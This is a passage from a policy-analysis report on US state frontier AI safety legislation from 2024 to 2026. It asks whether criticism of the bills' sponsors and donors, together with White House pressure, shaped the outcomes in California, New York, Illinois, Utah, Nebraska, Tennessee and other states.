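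Frontier AI safety bills have a mix of these features. It helps that large majorities in both parties say they want rules for AI. But a published safety plan does not directly benefit a household the way health insurance does, and the harm it addresses has mostly not happened. The child-safety plans in Utah's HB 286 and Nebraska's LB 1083 gave sponsors something more familiar to talk about, but they also gave opponents more text to criticise, as the exceptions did in Maine.

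## California, New York and Illinois: AI safety laws under attack for their backers

Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California, New York and Illinois passed four closely related frontier AI safety bills. Two of the three groups that sponsored California's SB 1047 also sponsored its successor, SB 53. New York's RAISE Act shares passages with SB 1047, and the Illinois bill builds on the laws of the other two states. The governors treated the bills very differently, so the backers explain little of the difference in results. The backers could still have made all four bills harder to pass, which a comparison of outcomes would not show.

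| Bill | Main duties beyond publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents | Votes | Governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Ability to shut a model down, yearly outside audits, no release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Senate 32–1, Assembly 48–16, Senate again 30–9 | Vetoed it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Protection for whistleblowers | Senate 37–0, Assembly 45–7 | Signed it |
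| New York RAISE Act, as first passed (2025) | No release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Passed both houses | Signed it after legislators agreed to amend it |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Outside audits of whether developers follow their own policies | Nearly unanimous | Said he would sign it |

### Two accounts of who wrote SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its formal sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis written for members before they voted, listed all three on its second page.

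Ball gives the fullest critical account in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, which the online magazine Pirate Wires published shortly before the Assembly's final vote. Ball argues that when ChatGPT made AI policy urgent, nearly all the groups working on it came from the effective altruist movement and depended on its money, and that legislators listened to them because nobody else had shown up. Wiener turned to Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. The center had by then received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, and it drafted the bill "in all but name". Ball contrasts this with the US Senate, which heard from more than 150 people with competing views and became calmer about AI.

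Ball also looks for the source of Wiener's sympathies. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that campaign for more housing, Wiener's best-known cause. California YIMBY had received $500,000 of that by the time it sponsored one of his housing bills. Ball thinks the movement is insular and stands to gain from regulation, since people who draft a law are well placed to get jobs enforcing it. Hendrycks had also co-founded a start-up that might have sold compliance services to developers.

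The newsletter From the New World blamed the bill on "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who paid a co-sponsor's salaries. Its later review of the fight named Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder convicted of fraud, as major backers of the AI safety movement.

None of these charges depends on where the groups were based. The Center for AI Safety is in San Francisco, the city Wiener represents, but its critics called it an outsider to Californian politics, a small circle with one main donor and few followers among voters. Ball makes both the fairness and reliability complaints described by the political theorists, and he spends more time on reliability.

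The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author sympathises with the safety movement, gave the supporters' side after the veto, relying on anonymous people who had worked for the bill. He agrees with Ball about the drafting, writing that the bill owed "much of its specifics and support" to its three co-sponsors, but he sees nothing sinister in that. He describes Economic Security California Action as an ally from outside the movement that wanted a public computing cluster and got it included in the bill as part of a deal.

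On this account, the important influence came from friends and donors of Newsom who opposed SB 1047. The investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021, apparently lobbied against the bill. Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, two other well-known Silicon Valley investors, also opposed it. The author concludes that they won because they had been building political influence for decades, while the safety movement had barely existed that long.

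Each side therefore attributes the other's success to money. Ball predicted that the bill's supporters would blame a defeat on shadowy billionaires. Neither account gives direct evidence that money changed a decision. Astral Codex Ten admits to not fully understanding why Conway cared about the bill, and Ball does not show that Wiener would have thought differently about AI without the housing grants.

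Two points also qualify Ball's charge about the Open Philanthropy money. The grants went to the charity, but its separate advocacy fund, which does not name its donors, sponsored the bill. Ball himself quotes Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, as saying that the charity set up the fund after policymakers, including Wiener, asked for a group that could do more direct policy work. Calvin's account fits the theory that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them.

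### How the opposition grew

CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces a Senate committee's analysis from April 2024, which lists 41 supporters and nine opponents. The opponents were all business associations. Most of the supporters were AI safety organisations and small technology companies, and some, such as student groups at Harvard and MIT, were far from California. Only a few, such as a council of ironworkers' unions, had an obvious following among the state's voters.

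By the end of August, more than 150 organisations and people opposed the bill, outnumbering supporters by more than three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. That implies roughly 50 supporters, not many more than in April. A legislator comparing the two sides would have seen the bill go from well supported to heavily outnumbered in four months. But the new opponents included start-up investors and companies with their own reasons to dislike the bill's content, so the swing does not measure distrust of the sponsors.

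The opponents' formal arguments were about the bill's effects. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reports that Meta wrote that the bill would deter innovation, Google wrote that it would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, and more than 130 start-up founders joined Y Combinator in warning of vague language. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a last appeal to legislators before a vote, called the bill fundamentally flawed and asked for a national approach. Companies that fund many lobby groups themselves may have seen little advantage in a debate about funding.

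Opposition in the Senate grew during this period. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article, reports that the Senate passed the bill by 32 to 1 in May and approved the amended version by 30 to 9 in August. Six more of the 40 senators voted the second time, so most of the eight extra noes could have come from people who had not voted in May. The amendments had made the bill milder, so they should not have lost it any votes. Something else had therefore changed some minds. Possible causes are the attack on the sponsors, the arrival of Meta, Google and OpenAI as opponents, and the public objections of Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, all Californian Democrats in Congress.

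The bill also changed at the industry's request. Anthropic had offered its support if Wiener made several changes, including dropping a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division. Wiener dropped it on 15 August, along with the penalty of perjury for false statements. The amendments also removed the state attorney general's power to sue a developer for negligence before any harm occurred, a change that Tech Policy Press attributed to pressure from technology and business lobbies. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, credited the amendments to productive conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers, and neither explanation involves the sponsors' donors.

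The attack on the backers had one traceable effect. After Pirate Wires wrote about Hendrycks's start-up, he announced that he would give up his stake in it. Astral Codex Ten reports that the stake was worth far less than the $20 million figure that had circulated, and that Hendrycks said he had separately turned down $20 million of equity in Elon Musk's company xAI. This was a legitimacy cost, but Hendrycks bore it personally to protect his credibility, and it did not hurt the bill.

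The fight may also have raised the movement's standing among some on the left. Socialists had often accused AI safety advocates of exaggerating AI's power to help technology companies sell it. Once Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, that was harder to believe, and the left-wing magazines *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs* published articles in favour of the bill. The *Jacobin* article is weaker evidence because, as *Astral Codex Ten* points out, its writer is himself an effective altruist.

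### What Newsom gave as his reasons

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he did not mention the sponsors, their donors or outside influence. Newsom (2024) called the bill "well-intentioned" and agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. His main objection was that the bill covered models according to their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, while the bill would put strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large one. He also rejected the claim that California had no role in AI safety, a claim that industry supporters of federal rules had come close to making.

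Astral Codex Ten considers this reasoning insincere, doubting that anyone wanted the bill to cover smaller models. Senator Scott Wiener's office also complained that the message criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. But Newsom did not invent the argument. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wrote that they believed small developers could build risky models, and that this was consistent with their position on SB 1047. These groups were unlikely to welcome a law that covered small developers, so the argument may have been tactical, but it was about the bill's content.

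Governors choose presentable reasons for a veto, so Newsom's silence about the backers is weak evidence of what he privately thought. His other decisions are better evidence. In 2021 he signed the housing bill that California YIMBY sponsored with Open Philanthropy funding. On the day he vetoed SB 1047, he announced a group of experts to develop a better approach, led by the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li. She had opposed the bill, and her AI start-up had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Andreessen Horowitz, the bill's most aggressive opponent, was one of her investors. Newsom evidently did not think that financial ties disqualified an adviser. A year later he signed a bill from two of SB 1047's sponsors.

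The votes the bill lost in the legislature could have mattered only in an attempt to override the governor's veto. An override takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had won 48. California's legislators almost never override a veto, so the bill would very probably have failed even with six more Assembly votes.

### SB 53 and the borrowed authority of the governor's report

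After Newsom's experts reported in June 2025, Wiener rewrote his existing bill, SB 53, to carry out some of their recommendations. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored it, as they had SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists 48 supporters, but not the fund or its parent charity.

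The group that critics had attacked most in 2024 was therefore absent in 2025. Its absence may be a legitimacy cost, if the group or Wiener judged that its name would hurt the bill, or the group may have had other priorities. The change would have done little to hide links to Open Philanthropy, since the new sponsor's director had worked there for seven years.

The list of supporters now also included the California Democratic Party, the state's federation of labour unions, the Californian branch of a large service workers' union and the University of California. Legislators could no longer dismiss the bill as the work of one small circle. The broader support may have answered the charge that outsiders were behind the bill, or the milder bill may simply have been easier to support. The 48 names on the list include both Encode and the Omidyar Network, a foundation that has funded it, so a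 legislator who treated them as 48 independent opinions would have counted a donor and its grantee separately.

The bill became narrower again in its last weeks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) says the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns.

| Provision | Before the last amendments | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
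| Revenue at which the heaviest duties begin | $100 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Largest penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| Assessments of models that developers use internally | Public | A confidential summary for the state |
| Power to redefine which developers are covered | Attorney general | Legislature, on a state department's advice |

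Each of these changes relieved a developer of some cost or risk. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry, and the committee's wording supports this. An attack on the sponsors might have made Wiener more willing to compromise, but the veto of his stronger bill a year earlier was reason enough.

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7, compared with 48 to 16 for SB 1047. Support did not grow, but the number of no votes fell by more than half. The Senate votes, 37–0 for SB 53 and 32–1 for SB 1047, are a poor comparison because the Senate voted on SB 53 in May, before the Assembly added the duty to publish safety plans.

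The charge that a donor's clients wrote the bill had no visible effect on the official debate over SB 53. The Chamber and its two allies objected to the revenue threshold, the risk to trade secrets and the special rules for whistleblowers. They thanked Wiener for his earlier changes and offered to drop their opposition if he amended the bill further. The Secure AI Project's letter of support discussed each recommendation in the governor's report, and the Chamber's letter quoted the same report to argue against the revenue threshold.

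That shared reference is the most interesting difference from 2024. The sponsors no longer needed legislators to trust them about the risks, because they could cite experts chosen by the governor and led by someone who had opposed the earlier bill. If the sponsors' reputation had been a handicap, citing a more trusted source was an easy way around it. A group in a state without such a report would have to find another respected local source.

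### New York's venture capital campaign

The outside group that spent most visibly in New York sided with the industry. Assembly member Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, and state senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. Its first version was stricter than SB 53. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training, whatever their revenue, and barred them from releasing a model that their own tests showed to be unreasonably dangerous. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An earlier draft of SB 1047, which set fines at 10% and 30% of a model's development cost, would have imposed the same amounts on a $100 million model.

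Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, both Californian, backed an effort to persuade Governor Kathy Hochul to veto New York's RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). Their start-up lobby, the American Innovators Network, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in the state. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that the network also spent over $100,000 on online advertisements against the act and other New York bills. Almost $60,000 of that went to Google advertisements about the act, which people saw more than six million times. Some Facebook advertisements supplied a form letter to send to the governor.

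One of the lobbying contracts promised "hyperlocal activation services", including recruiting people to speak up, online petitions and community outreach. This comes close to astroturfing, since the money came from investors on the other side of the country. But the network was not well hidden, because Transformer could trace most of the spending through state disclosure records and the platforms' advertising archives.

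The act's sponsors made the outsider charge against their opponents. Bores said he had sent the largest AI companies a draft about a year earlier and another before he introduced the bill, and that some had replied in detail. He accused "venture capital groups in California" of refusing to discuss the text and then spending heavily to kill it. Gounardes said he had not seen such intense lobbying since his bill to protect children on social media two years earlier.

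There is little sign that these complaints hurt the industry with the governor. New York's governors can negotiate amendments to a bill after the legislature has passed it. The investors wanted Hochul to veto the act. She signed it, but only on condition that legislators rewrite it to match California's law almost exactly. People close to the negotiations had expected to lose the clauses that went beyond SB 53, such as the ban on releasing dangerous models.

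Her choice of replacement also counts against the idea that she was reacting to the safety groups, because Encode and the Secure AI Project had sponsored SB 53. A governor who wanted to keep national advocates from writing her state's laws would have been unlikely to ask for the text they had sponsored in California. She may have preferred it for several reasons, including the industry's wish for a single set of duties and the lower risk of following a state that had gone first, but all of them concern what the law says rather than who sponsored it.

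New Yorkers' opinions are harder to judge. Transformer cites polling in which 84% supported the act, but such figures depend heavily on how the question is worded. The advertisements warned of thousands of lost jobs, and nobody has published a poll that would show whether they reduced support.

### Illinois and the warning from Washington

In the spring of 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which covers the largest AI models and uses California's definition of catastrophe. Six months earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI rules. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that had them. Pluribus News' *Blue states push toward de facto national AI safety standard* describes SB 315 as an act of defiance.

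The Illinois bill would also require developers to hire an independent auditor to check whether they comply with their own safety policies, a requirement California had dropped a year earlier. The bill still drew nearly unanimous support, including from most Republicans, according to *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, said he would sign it, and in mid-June it was awaiting his signature. When Levy asked the sponsor, state senator Mary Edly-Allen, about the president's threat, she replied that Illinois was "pretty independent".

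The two reports describe a conflict with the White House, and neither mentions a dispute over advocacy groups or donors. Such a dispute might have taken place in committee without reaching the national press, but it cannot have lost the bill many votes, because the bill passed almost unanimously. The bill was also clearly following California and New York, so Illinois is better evidence than California that legislators in both parties will accept this kind of law when its origins are no secret.

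The federal warning was also an attempt by outsiders to tell state legislators what to do, and it seems to have failed completely in Illinois. Most Republicans there did not heed it, though they had the most reason to. By June the White House had not sued any state over an AI law or withheld any money, so legislators may have decided that the threat was empty. In Utah, where the president's opinion counted for more, a bill stalled after Republican legislators received a similar warning.

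### Content, endorsements and public mood

Public opinion cannot explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, because Californians already supported the first bill. According to Astral Codex Ten, people on both sides agreed on a fairer wording after the Chamber's slanted poll, and respondents then favoured SB 1047 by 62% to 25%. Public opinion may explain more of the change among politicians by 2026. Levy reports that legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills that year than the year before, despite the president's order. Legislators who constantly hear about chatbots and children may find it easier to vote for a safety plan, whoever drafted it.

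Industry endorsements changed less between the two California bills than the number and strength of the opponents did. Anthropic supported both. In 2024 it told Newsom that the amended SB 1047's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", and Musk also endorsed that bill. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a warmer letter supporting SB 53, in which it criticised the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 under their own names, while the eight opponents listed in the Senate analysis of SB 53 are all associations.

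The industry probably retreated largely because the text was narrower, which is the best single explanation for the two Californian outcomes. Developers that already published safety policies gave up little by accepting a law that required them to. The explanation also fits New York, where the governor was willing to sign once the act resembled California's.

It fits Illinois less well, since legislators there added an audit requirement that California had removed. But the Illinois audit checks a developer against its own policy, whereas SB 1047's auditor would have checked it against all the duties in the statute, including the duty not to release an unreasonably dangerous model. By 2026 California's law also required the largest developers to publish such policies. The extra burden was the cost of an auditor, which is small for a company with $500 million in revenue.

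## Texas, Virginia, Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee: conservative objections to outside AI groups

Republican officials decided the outcome of AI bills in Texas, Virginia, Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, where the bills faced opponents who had mattered little in Illinois. Conservative think tanks and journalists attacked the organisations behind the bills, and the White House attacked the bills themselves. Most of the bills failed or were cut back, and the order of events helps to show which attack caused this.

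### The think tank that convened 200 lawmakers

The earliest of these attacks targeted the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank in Washington, D.C., funded by corporations and foundations. In the autumn before the 2025 legislative sessions, FPF (2024) announced that it had convened over 200 state lawmakers from more than 45 states to work on AI policy. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, had planned the group in 2023, and it began with about 60 members, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*.

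The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) provided administrative support and lawmakers set the agenda, according to FPF's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*. Maroney chaired the steering committee, whose members included Republicans from Alaska, Florida and Texas. Expert briefings alternated with closed sessions for lawmakers and their staff. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, urged members to ban algorithmic discrimination and let individuals sue. A speaker from the software industry's trade association argued for rules that covered only high-risk uses, according to SIIA's *Striking the Balance*.

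The working group was mainly concerned with software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, rather than with frontier models. Colorado passed the first broad law on the subject in 2024, modeled on Maroney's failed Connecticut bill. That December, 62 legislators from 32 states signed an open letter promising draft model bills by early January. The letter was published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The signers added that a model bill from some members did not imply endorsement by the rest. They included Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican who was preparing his own AI bill.

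### Why FPF withdrew

The resulting bills generally required AI developers to share information with the businesses that used their systems, and required those businesses to check the systems for bias. Free-market groups thought this would slow innovation. Consumer groups also disliked the bills, because businesses could avoid the requirements by having a person review each decision, according to the R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*.

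On 24 January 2025 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, challenged FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, on social media about FPF's part in promoting the bills. An op-ed then brought up the federal grants FPF had won under President Biden. Together the charges suggested that Biden administration money had helped pay for regulation in Republican states.

Polonetsky replied on 25 February in a statement on the Future of Privacy Forum's website. He wrote that over 90% of FPF's funding came from the private sector, that the federal grants supported work on privacy technology and data transfers, and that no grant had paid for the working group or any other work on state legislation. He also denied that FPF had played any role in the Texas bill, and wrote that Capriglione had worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group that President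 Trump's agriculture secretary used to lead. Polonetsky announced that FPF would stop supporting the working group because "misperceptions" about it could spread to the rest of FPF's work.

This is the clearest case of a legitimacy cost in the AI disputes. FPF's chief executive said it left because of its reputation, and FPF did not say it had changed its mind about the group's value. He also thought the charges were false, so an accusation can lead an organization to give up its role even when it rejects the accusation. But no lawmaker is known to have asked FPF to leave, and the members still seemed to value the role it gave up to protect its standing with people outside the group.

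FPF may also have had a financial reason to withdraw. In January Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI and told agencies to end "equity-related" grants. In a letter of 7 April, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, asked whether Trump's order explained the withdrawal and how far the grants had influenced FPF's work in the states (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025).

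Cruz's best evidence was a February 2024 press release in which FPF announced its grants under a headline about advancing the White House's executive order on AI. FPF later changed the headline to one about privacy technology and removed the references to equity. The edits show that FPF wanted to distance itself from Biden's policy, but not that the grants had paid for work on state bills. Cruz also complained that FPF would not name the group's members outside the steering committee, and he demanded documents and a list of meetings by 21 April. His letter came six weeks after the withdrawal, so it cannot have been the cause.

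Cruz and Polonetsky contradicted each other about Texas. Cruz's letter listed the Texas bill, along with Virginia's and Colorado's, among measures developed with FPF's help. Capriglione's seat on the steering committee connects the working group to his bill, but it does not show that FPF's staff helped write it. The working group's connection to Virginia's HB 2094 is firmer. National Law Review's *States Shifting Focus on AI and Automated Decision-Making* (2025) traces the bill to the Colorado law and a model bill from the working group.

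### What happened to the Texas and Virginia bills

On 14 March 2025 Capriglione introduced a much weaker version of his bill, which dealt mainly with the government's own use of AI. That month Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed HB 2094, saying its rigid framework would burden small firms and start-ups that lacked large legal departments. Both events followed the attack on FPF, so the attack could have contributed to them.

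The bills also did badly where a conservative attack on FPF should have mattered less. According to Pluribus News' *AI regulation faces mounting hurdles*, similar bills failed in Georgia, Iowa, Maryland and New Mexico. In Colorado, Democrats tried to weaken their own law, and the Democratic governor wanted to delay it. Maroney removed the rules on algorithmic discrimination from his Connecticut bill. Neither an industry lobbyist nor Virginia's sponsor, the Democrat Michelle Maldonado, mentioned FPF in explaining the setbacks. The lobbyist said the 2024 election had emboldened opponents of AI regulation and that officials feared economic harm, and Maldonado blamed a coordinated campaign against state bills.

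As a Republican on the working group's steering committee, Capriglione had more reason than most to distance himself from it. But business groups and free-market advocates had also objected to his bill's requirements, and the new version addressed those objections. Governor Greg Abbott later signed it, according to The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*. Capriglione's ties to the group may have made him compromise sooner, but they did not prevent his bill from becoming law.

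### What the lawmakers lost

The lawmakers lost the staff who organised their meetings and a place to hear advocates and companies discuss the same draft. They also lost help agreeing on definitions. Some companies had reason to want that help too, because technology firms had told legislators they disliked having different rules in each state. Legislators with few staff of their own probably lost the most.

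The closest replacement, the State AI Policy Forum at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, first met seven months later, on 26 September 2025. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* described it as a new group that would give legislators a fresh start. In the months between, a US House committee proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. State lawmakers across the country quickly denounced the idea, which showed they could still respond to a threat without FPF.

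The Princeton forum has a narrower purpose. In *The State AI Policy Forum*, Kshirsagar (2025) described it as a place for learning rather than advocacy, with a steering committee of legislators that chooses the topics. Drafting shared bills was not among its stated purposes. A university is also harder to attack than a think tank funded by companies. But meetings are by invitation, and attendees may not reveal who said what, so Cruz's complaint about unnamed members could also apply to Princeton.

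The loss was also limited because lawmakers had other places to meet. The National Conference of State Legislatures already ran an AI task force with some of the same members. Future Caucus, a network of younger lawmakers, has a task force co-chaired by Doug Fiefia, who introduced Utah's HB 286, and Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat who had signed the working group's open letter.

### Utah's HB 286 and its backers

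Encode and the Secure AI Project faced a similar accusation in 2026, and they did more than FPF to invite it, because they openly lobbied for particular bills. Encode gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign on 14 January, days before he introduced HB 286. The Secure AI Project hired Greg Curtis, the former Republican speaker, and a local official as lobbyists. According to the Washington Examiner, its analyst Andrew Doris had registered to lobby in Utah in October 2025, more than two months before the bill appeared.

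Fiefia was already interested in the subject before the gift, though it looks like payment for a bill. In 2025 he had passed a law that requires social media companies to let users move their data to rival services. Mike Watson of the conservative Capital Research Center sees nothing inherently wrong with a conservative group taking liberal money, but thinks people should be suspicious if the group moves left as the money arrives. That test is reasonable, and Fiefia passes it because his record predates the gift.

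On 27 January a House committee approved HB 286 by eight votes to none, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). The bill's sponsors also released a statewide poll showing 90% support (TechBuzz News, 2026). The press release in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* quoted Doris and Encode's Adam Billen. Legislators could therefore have known from the start that two national groups supported the bill, but they could not have learned from the release who funded those groups.

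### How the bill died

On 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo to the Utah Senate's majority leader, Kirk Cullimore. In *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the office declared itself "categorically opposed" and called HB 286 "an unfixable bill". The memo contains no legal argument, proposed amendment or mention of the bill's backers.

Days later Casey Snider, the Republican majority leader of the state House, moved to "circle" the bill, which means setting it aside without a vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). The House never voted on it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate, but PBS Utah's *What's next for bills that didn't pass the Legislature* confirms that it never left the House.

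Utah's leaders did not blame the outside groups. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (Cabrera, 2026) reported that Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's concern about a state making rules that touched on national security, and that the House would keep studying the bill. Melissa McKay, of a Utah group that supported the bill, told Axios that the memo had created enough confusion to doom it (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026). The Dossier, a newsletter fiercely hostile to Encode, also wrote that the bill failed only because the White House pushed back.

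The Washington Examiner's report on the outside funders of HB 286 cannot have killed the bill, because the House had shelved it at least six days earlier. Cabrera found the bill already circled, or shelved, on 26 February. The Examiner's report appeared between 4 and 19 March, probably after the session ended on 6 March, the day that Axios' *What we're watching on the last day of the legislative session* (2026) covered. On that last day, the House filed HB 286 with the bills that had not passed, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

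Legislators and the White House could have heard about the funders privately. If the administration opposed the bill partly because it disliked Encode's donors, the bill's ties to Encode had a legitimacy cost that did not show in the memo. But the White House was discouraging almost all state AI laws at the time, including one that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, supported. That bill passed Florida's Senate but failed, as the Encode-backed bill did, after the House speaker refused to bring it up, saying he shared the White House's view.

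Fiefia's other AI bill, HB 438, would have set safety rules for companion chatbots, which imitate friendship or romance. The House passed it by 68 votes to 1, and it fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. Both bills were before the House in the same session, so members who wanted to punish Fiefia for the $10,000 gift from Encode could have voted against HB 438, and at most one did. The bills differed in content, however, since HB 438 governed how chatbots treat their users and HB 286 put duties on the companies that build the largest models.

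### Calling the White House an outsider

During the session, HB 286's supporters complained of outside interference more often than its opponents did, and they directed the complaint at the White House. Encode's mass texts described the opposition as the work of "an unelected White House bureaucrat". ParentsRISE!, an online safety group, said that officials in Washington who would not meet grieving families had "not earned the authority" to kill the bill. Other supporters in Utah paid for billboards attacking David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. Encode's objection to influence from Washington was weakened by its own lobbying report, which gave a Washington address.

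Elected Republicans also objected to outside interference. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reported that Governor Spencer Cox, in Washington on 19 February, objected to federal meddling. On 3 March more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to stop pressing Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). In April an unnamed Republican legislator told Axios that "unelected bureaucrats" were weighing in where they should not (*Scoop*, 2026).

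The complaints did not revive the bill. State leaders gave way to the outsider with the most power over their party, even though the governor and many fellow Republicans had publicly said it was interfering. Resentment of outsiders therefore seems to depend on how they can help or hurt a legislator, as the experiment on donors' access to congressional offices also suggested.

The text campaign was also aimed at the wrong decision. Calls from constituents have changed legislators' votes in experiments, but the House never voted on HB 286. Persuading a dozen ordinary members would have made no difference unless those members also persuaded the majority leader to bring the bill back.

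### Nebraska's LB 1083

In Nebraska, Encode and the Secure AI Project hired lobbyists from the same law firm within days of each other in early January. Senator Tanya Storer, a Republican, introduced LB 1083 on 15 January. The Washington Examiner found in public records that the two groups had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there by mid-March, not counting their own staff's time. The newspaper called this considerable for a state campaign, but the start-up lobby backed by Andreessen Horowitz had signed contracts worth five times as much in New York.

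The similarity between Nebraska's bill and Utah's is better evidence that the groups supplied the draft than the short gap between the lobbyists' hiring and the bill's introduction, which the Washington Examiner found suspicious. Groups usually hire lobbyists just before a session opens, and legislators usually introduce bills just after, so the two events would fall close together whoever had written the bill.

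The groups found strong local allies. The Nebraska Legislature's record of the committee's hearing lists Doris, the state attorney general's office, the Nebraska Family Alliance and the Nebraska Catholic Conference as speaking in favour, and no opponents. The committee approved the bill 7–0, with one member absent. Storer had made it her priority bill, a designation that improves a bill's chance of reaching the floor. Each senator gets only one per session, so she probably did not find the bill's backers embarrassing.

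LB 1083 reached the floor agenda on 24 March but did not advance. The Legislature postponed it indefinitely on 17 April, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026). FastDemocracy's *LB 1185* (2026) shows that the Legislature also indefinitely postponed LB 1185 that day, a chatbot bill whose contents it had already enacted. The postponement of LB 1083 was therefore probably routine end-of-session clearing rather than a judgment on the bill or its backers.

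The chatbot bill succeeded because senators attached it to LB 525, a farm data bill that Senator Jacobson had introduced at the governor's request. The combined bill passed 49 to 0, according to BillSponsor's *Nebraska Nebraska Legislature Bill 525* (2026), and the governor approved it on 14 April, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026). Jacobson had also voted for LB 1083 in committee. The chatbot bill had reached the floor agenda on 18 February, nearly five weeks before LB 1083. That earlier start and the attachment to a bill the governor wanted can explain the different results without any hostility to Encode, although a leader who disliked the groups could also have let LB 1083 run out of time without saying why.

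### Tennessee's HB 1898

Tennessee's bill got furthest. Both groups registered lobbyists before Representative Zachary and Senator Yager, both Republicans, introduced it. UCBJ's *Series of lawsuits has alleged that AI chatbots contributed to the deaths* reported that 88% of 503 likely voters polled in February supported such a law. Yager relied on the figure, saying he did not need to think twice when nine in ten voters wanted action.

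The White House asked for changes to the bill instead of calling it unfixable. A state senator said on the floor that the White House had phoned him and asked him to remove several provisions (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* reports that Doris told a state advisory council in mid-April that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the new text reflected its comments. The amended version applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and to chatbots with at least a million monthly users. It exempted chatbots for video games and customer service, and let companies publish summaries instead of full internal documents.

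Two national organisations still opposed it. The trade association NetChoice told senators that the bill's requirements were vague and conflicted with federal policy. The Council for Citizens Against Government Waste (2026) wrote to every House member on behalf of its 5,441 members and supporters in Tennessee. They make up fewer than one in a thousand of the state's residents, but citing them allowed a national group to claim local support.

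The Tennessee House passed HB 1898 on 16 April by 94 votes to none. The Senate had sent its own version back to committee the day before, and the bill never passed there. The *Research Plan* (2026) of TACIR, the state's intergovernmental advisory commission, lists it among four chatbot bills from that session. Only one of the four became law with its rules intact, and it forbids chatbots to present themselves as qualified mental health professionals. Legislators turned two others into requests for a study, and the press reports on Encode and the Secure AI Project do not link the groups to either bill. Bills that put broad duties on AI companies did badly in Tennessee that year even without these groups' backing.

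### Whether exposure changed any votes

| Bill | Recorded votes to advance or pass it | When it stalled | Washington Examiner's report on the groups in that state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | 8–0 | By 26 February | Between 4 and 19 March |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | 7–0 | 17 April | 22 April |
| Tennessee HB 1898 | 7–0, 20–0, 11–0, 94–0 | 15 April, in the Senate | 22 April |

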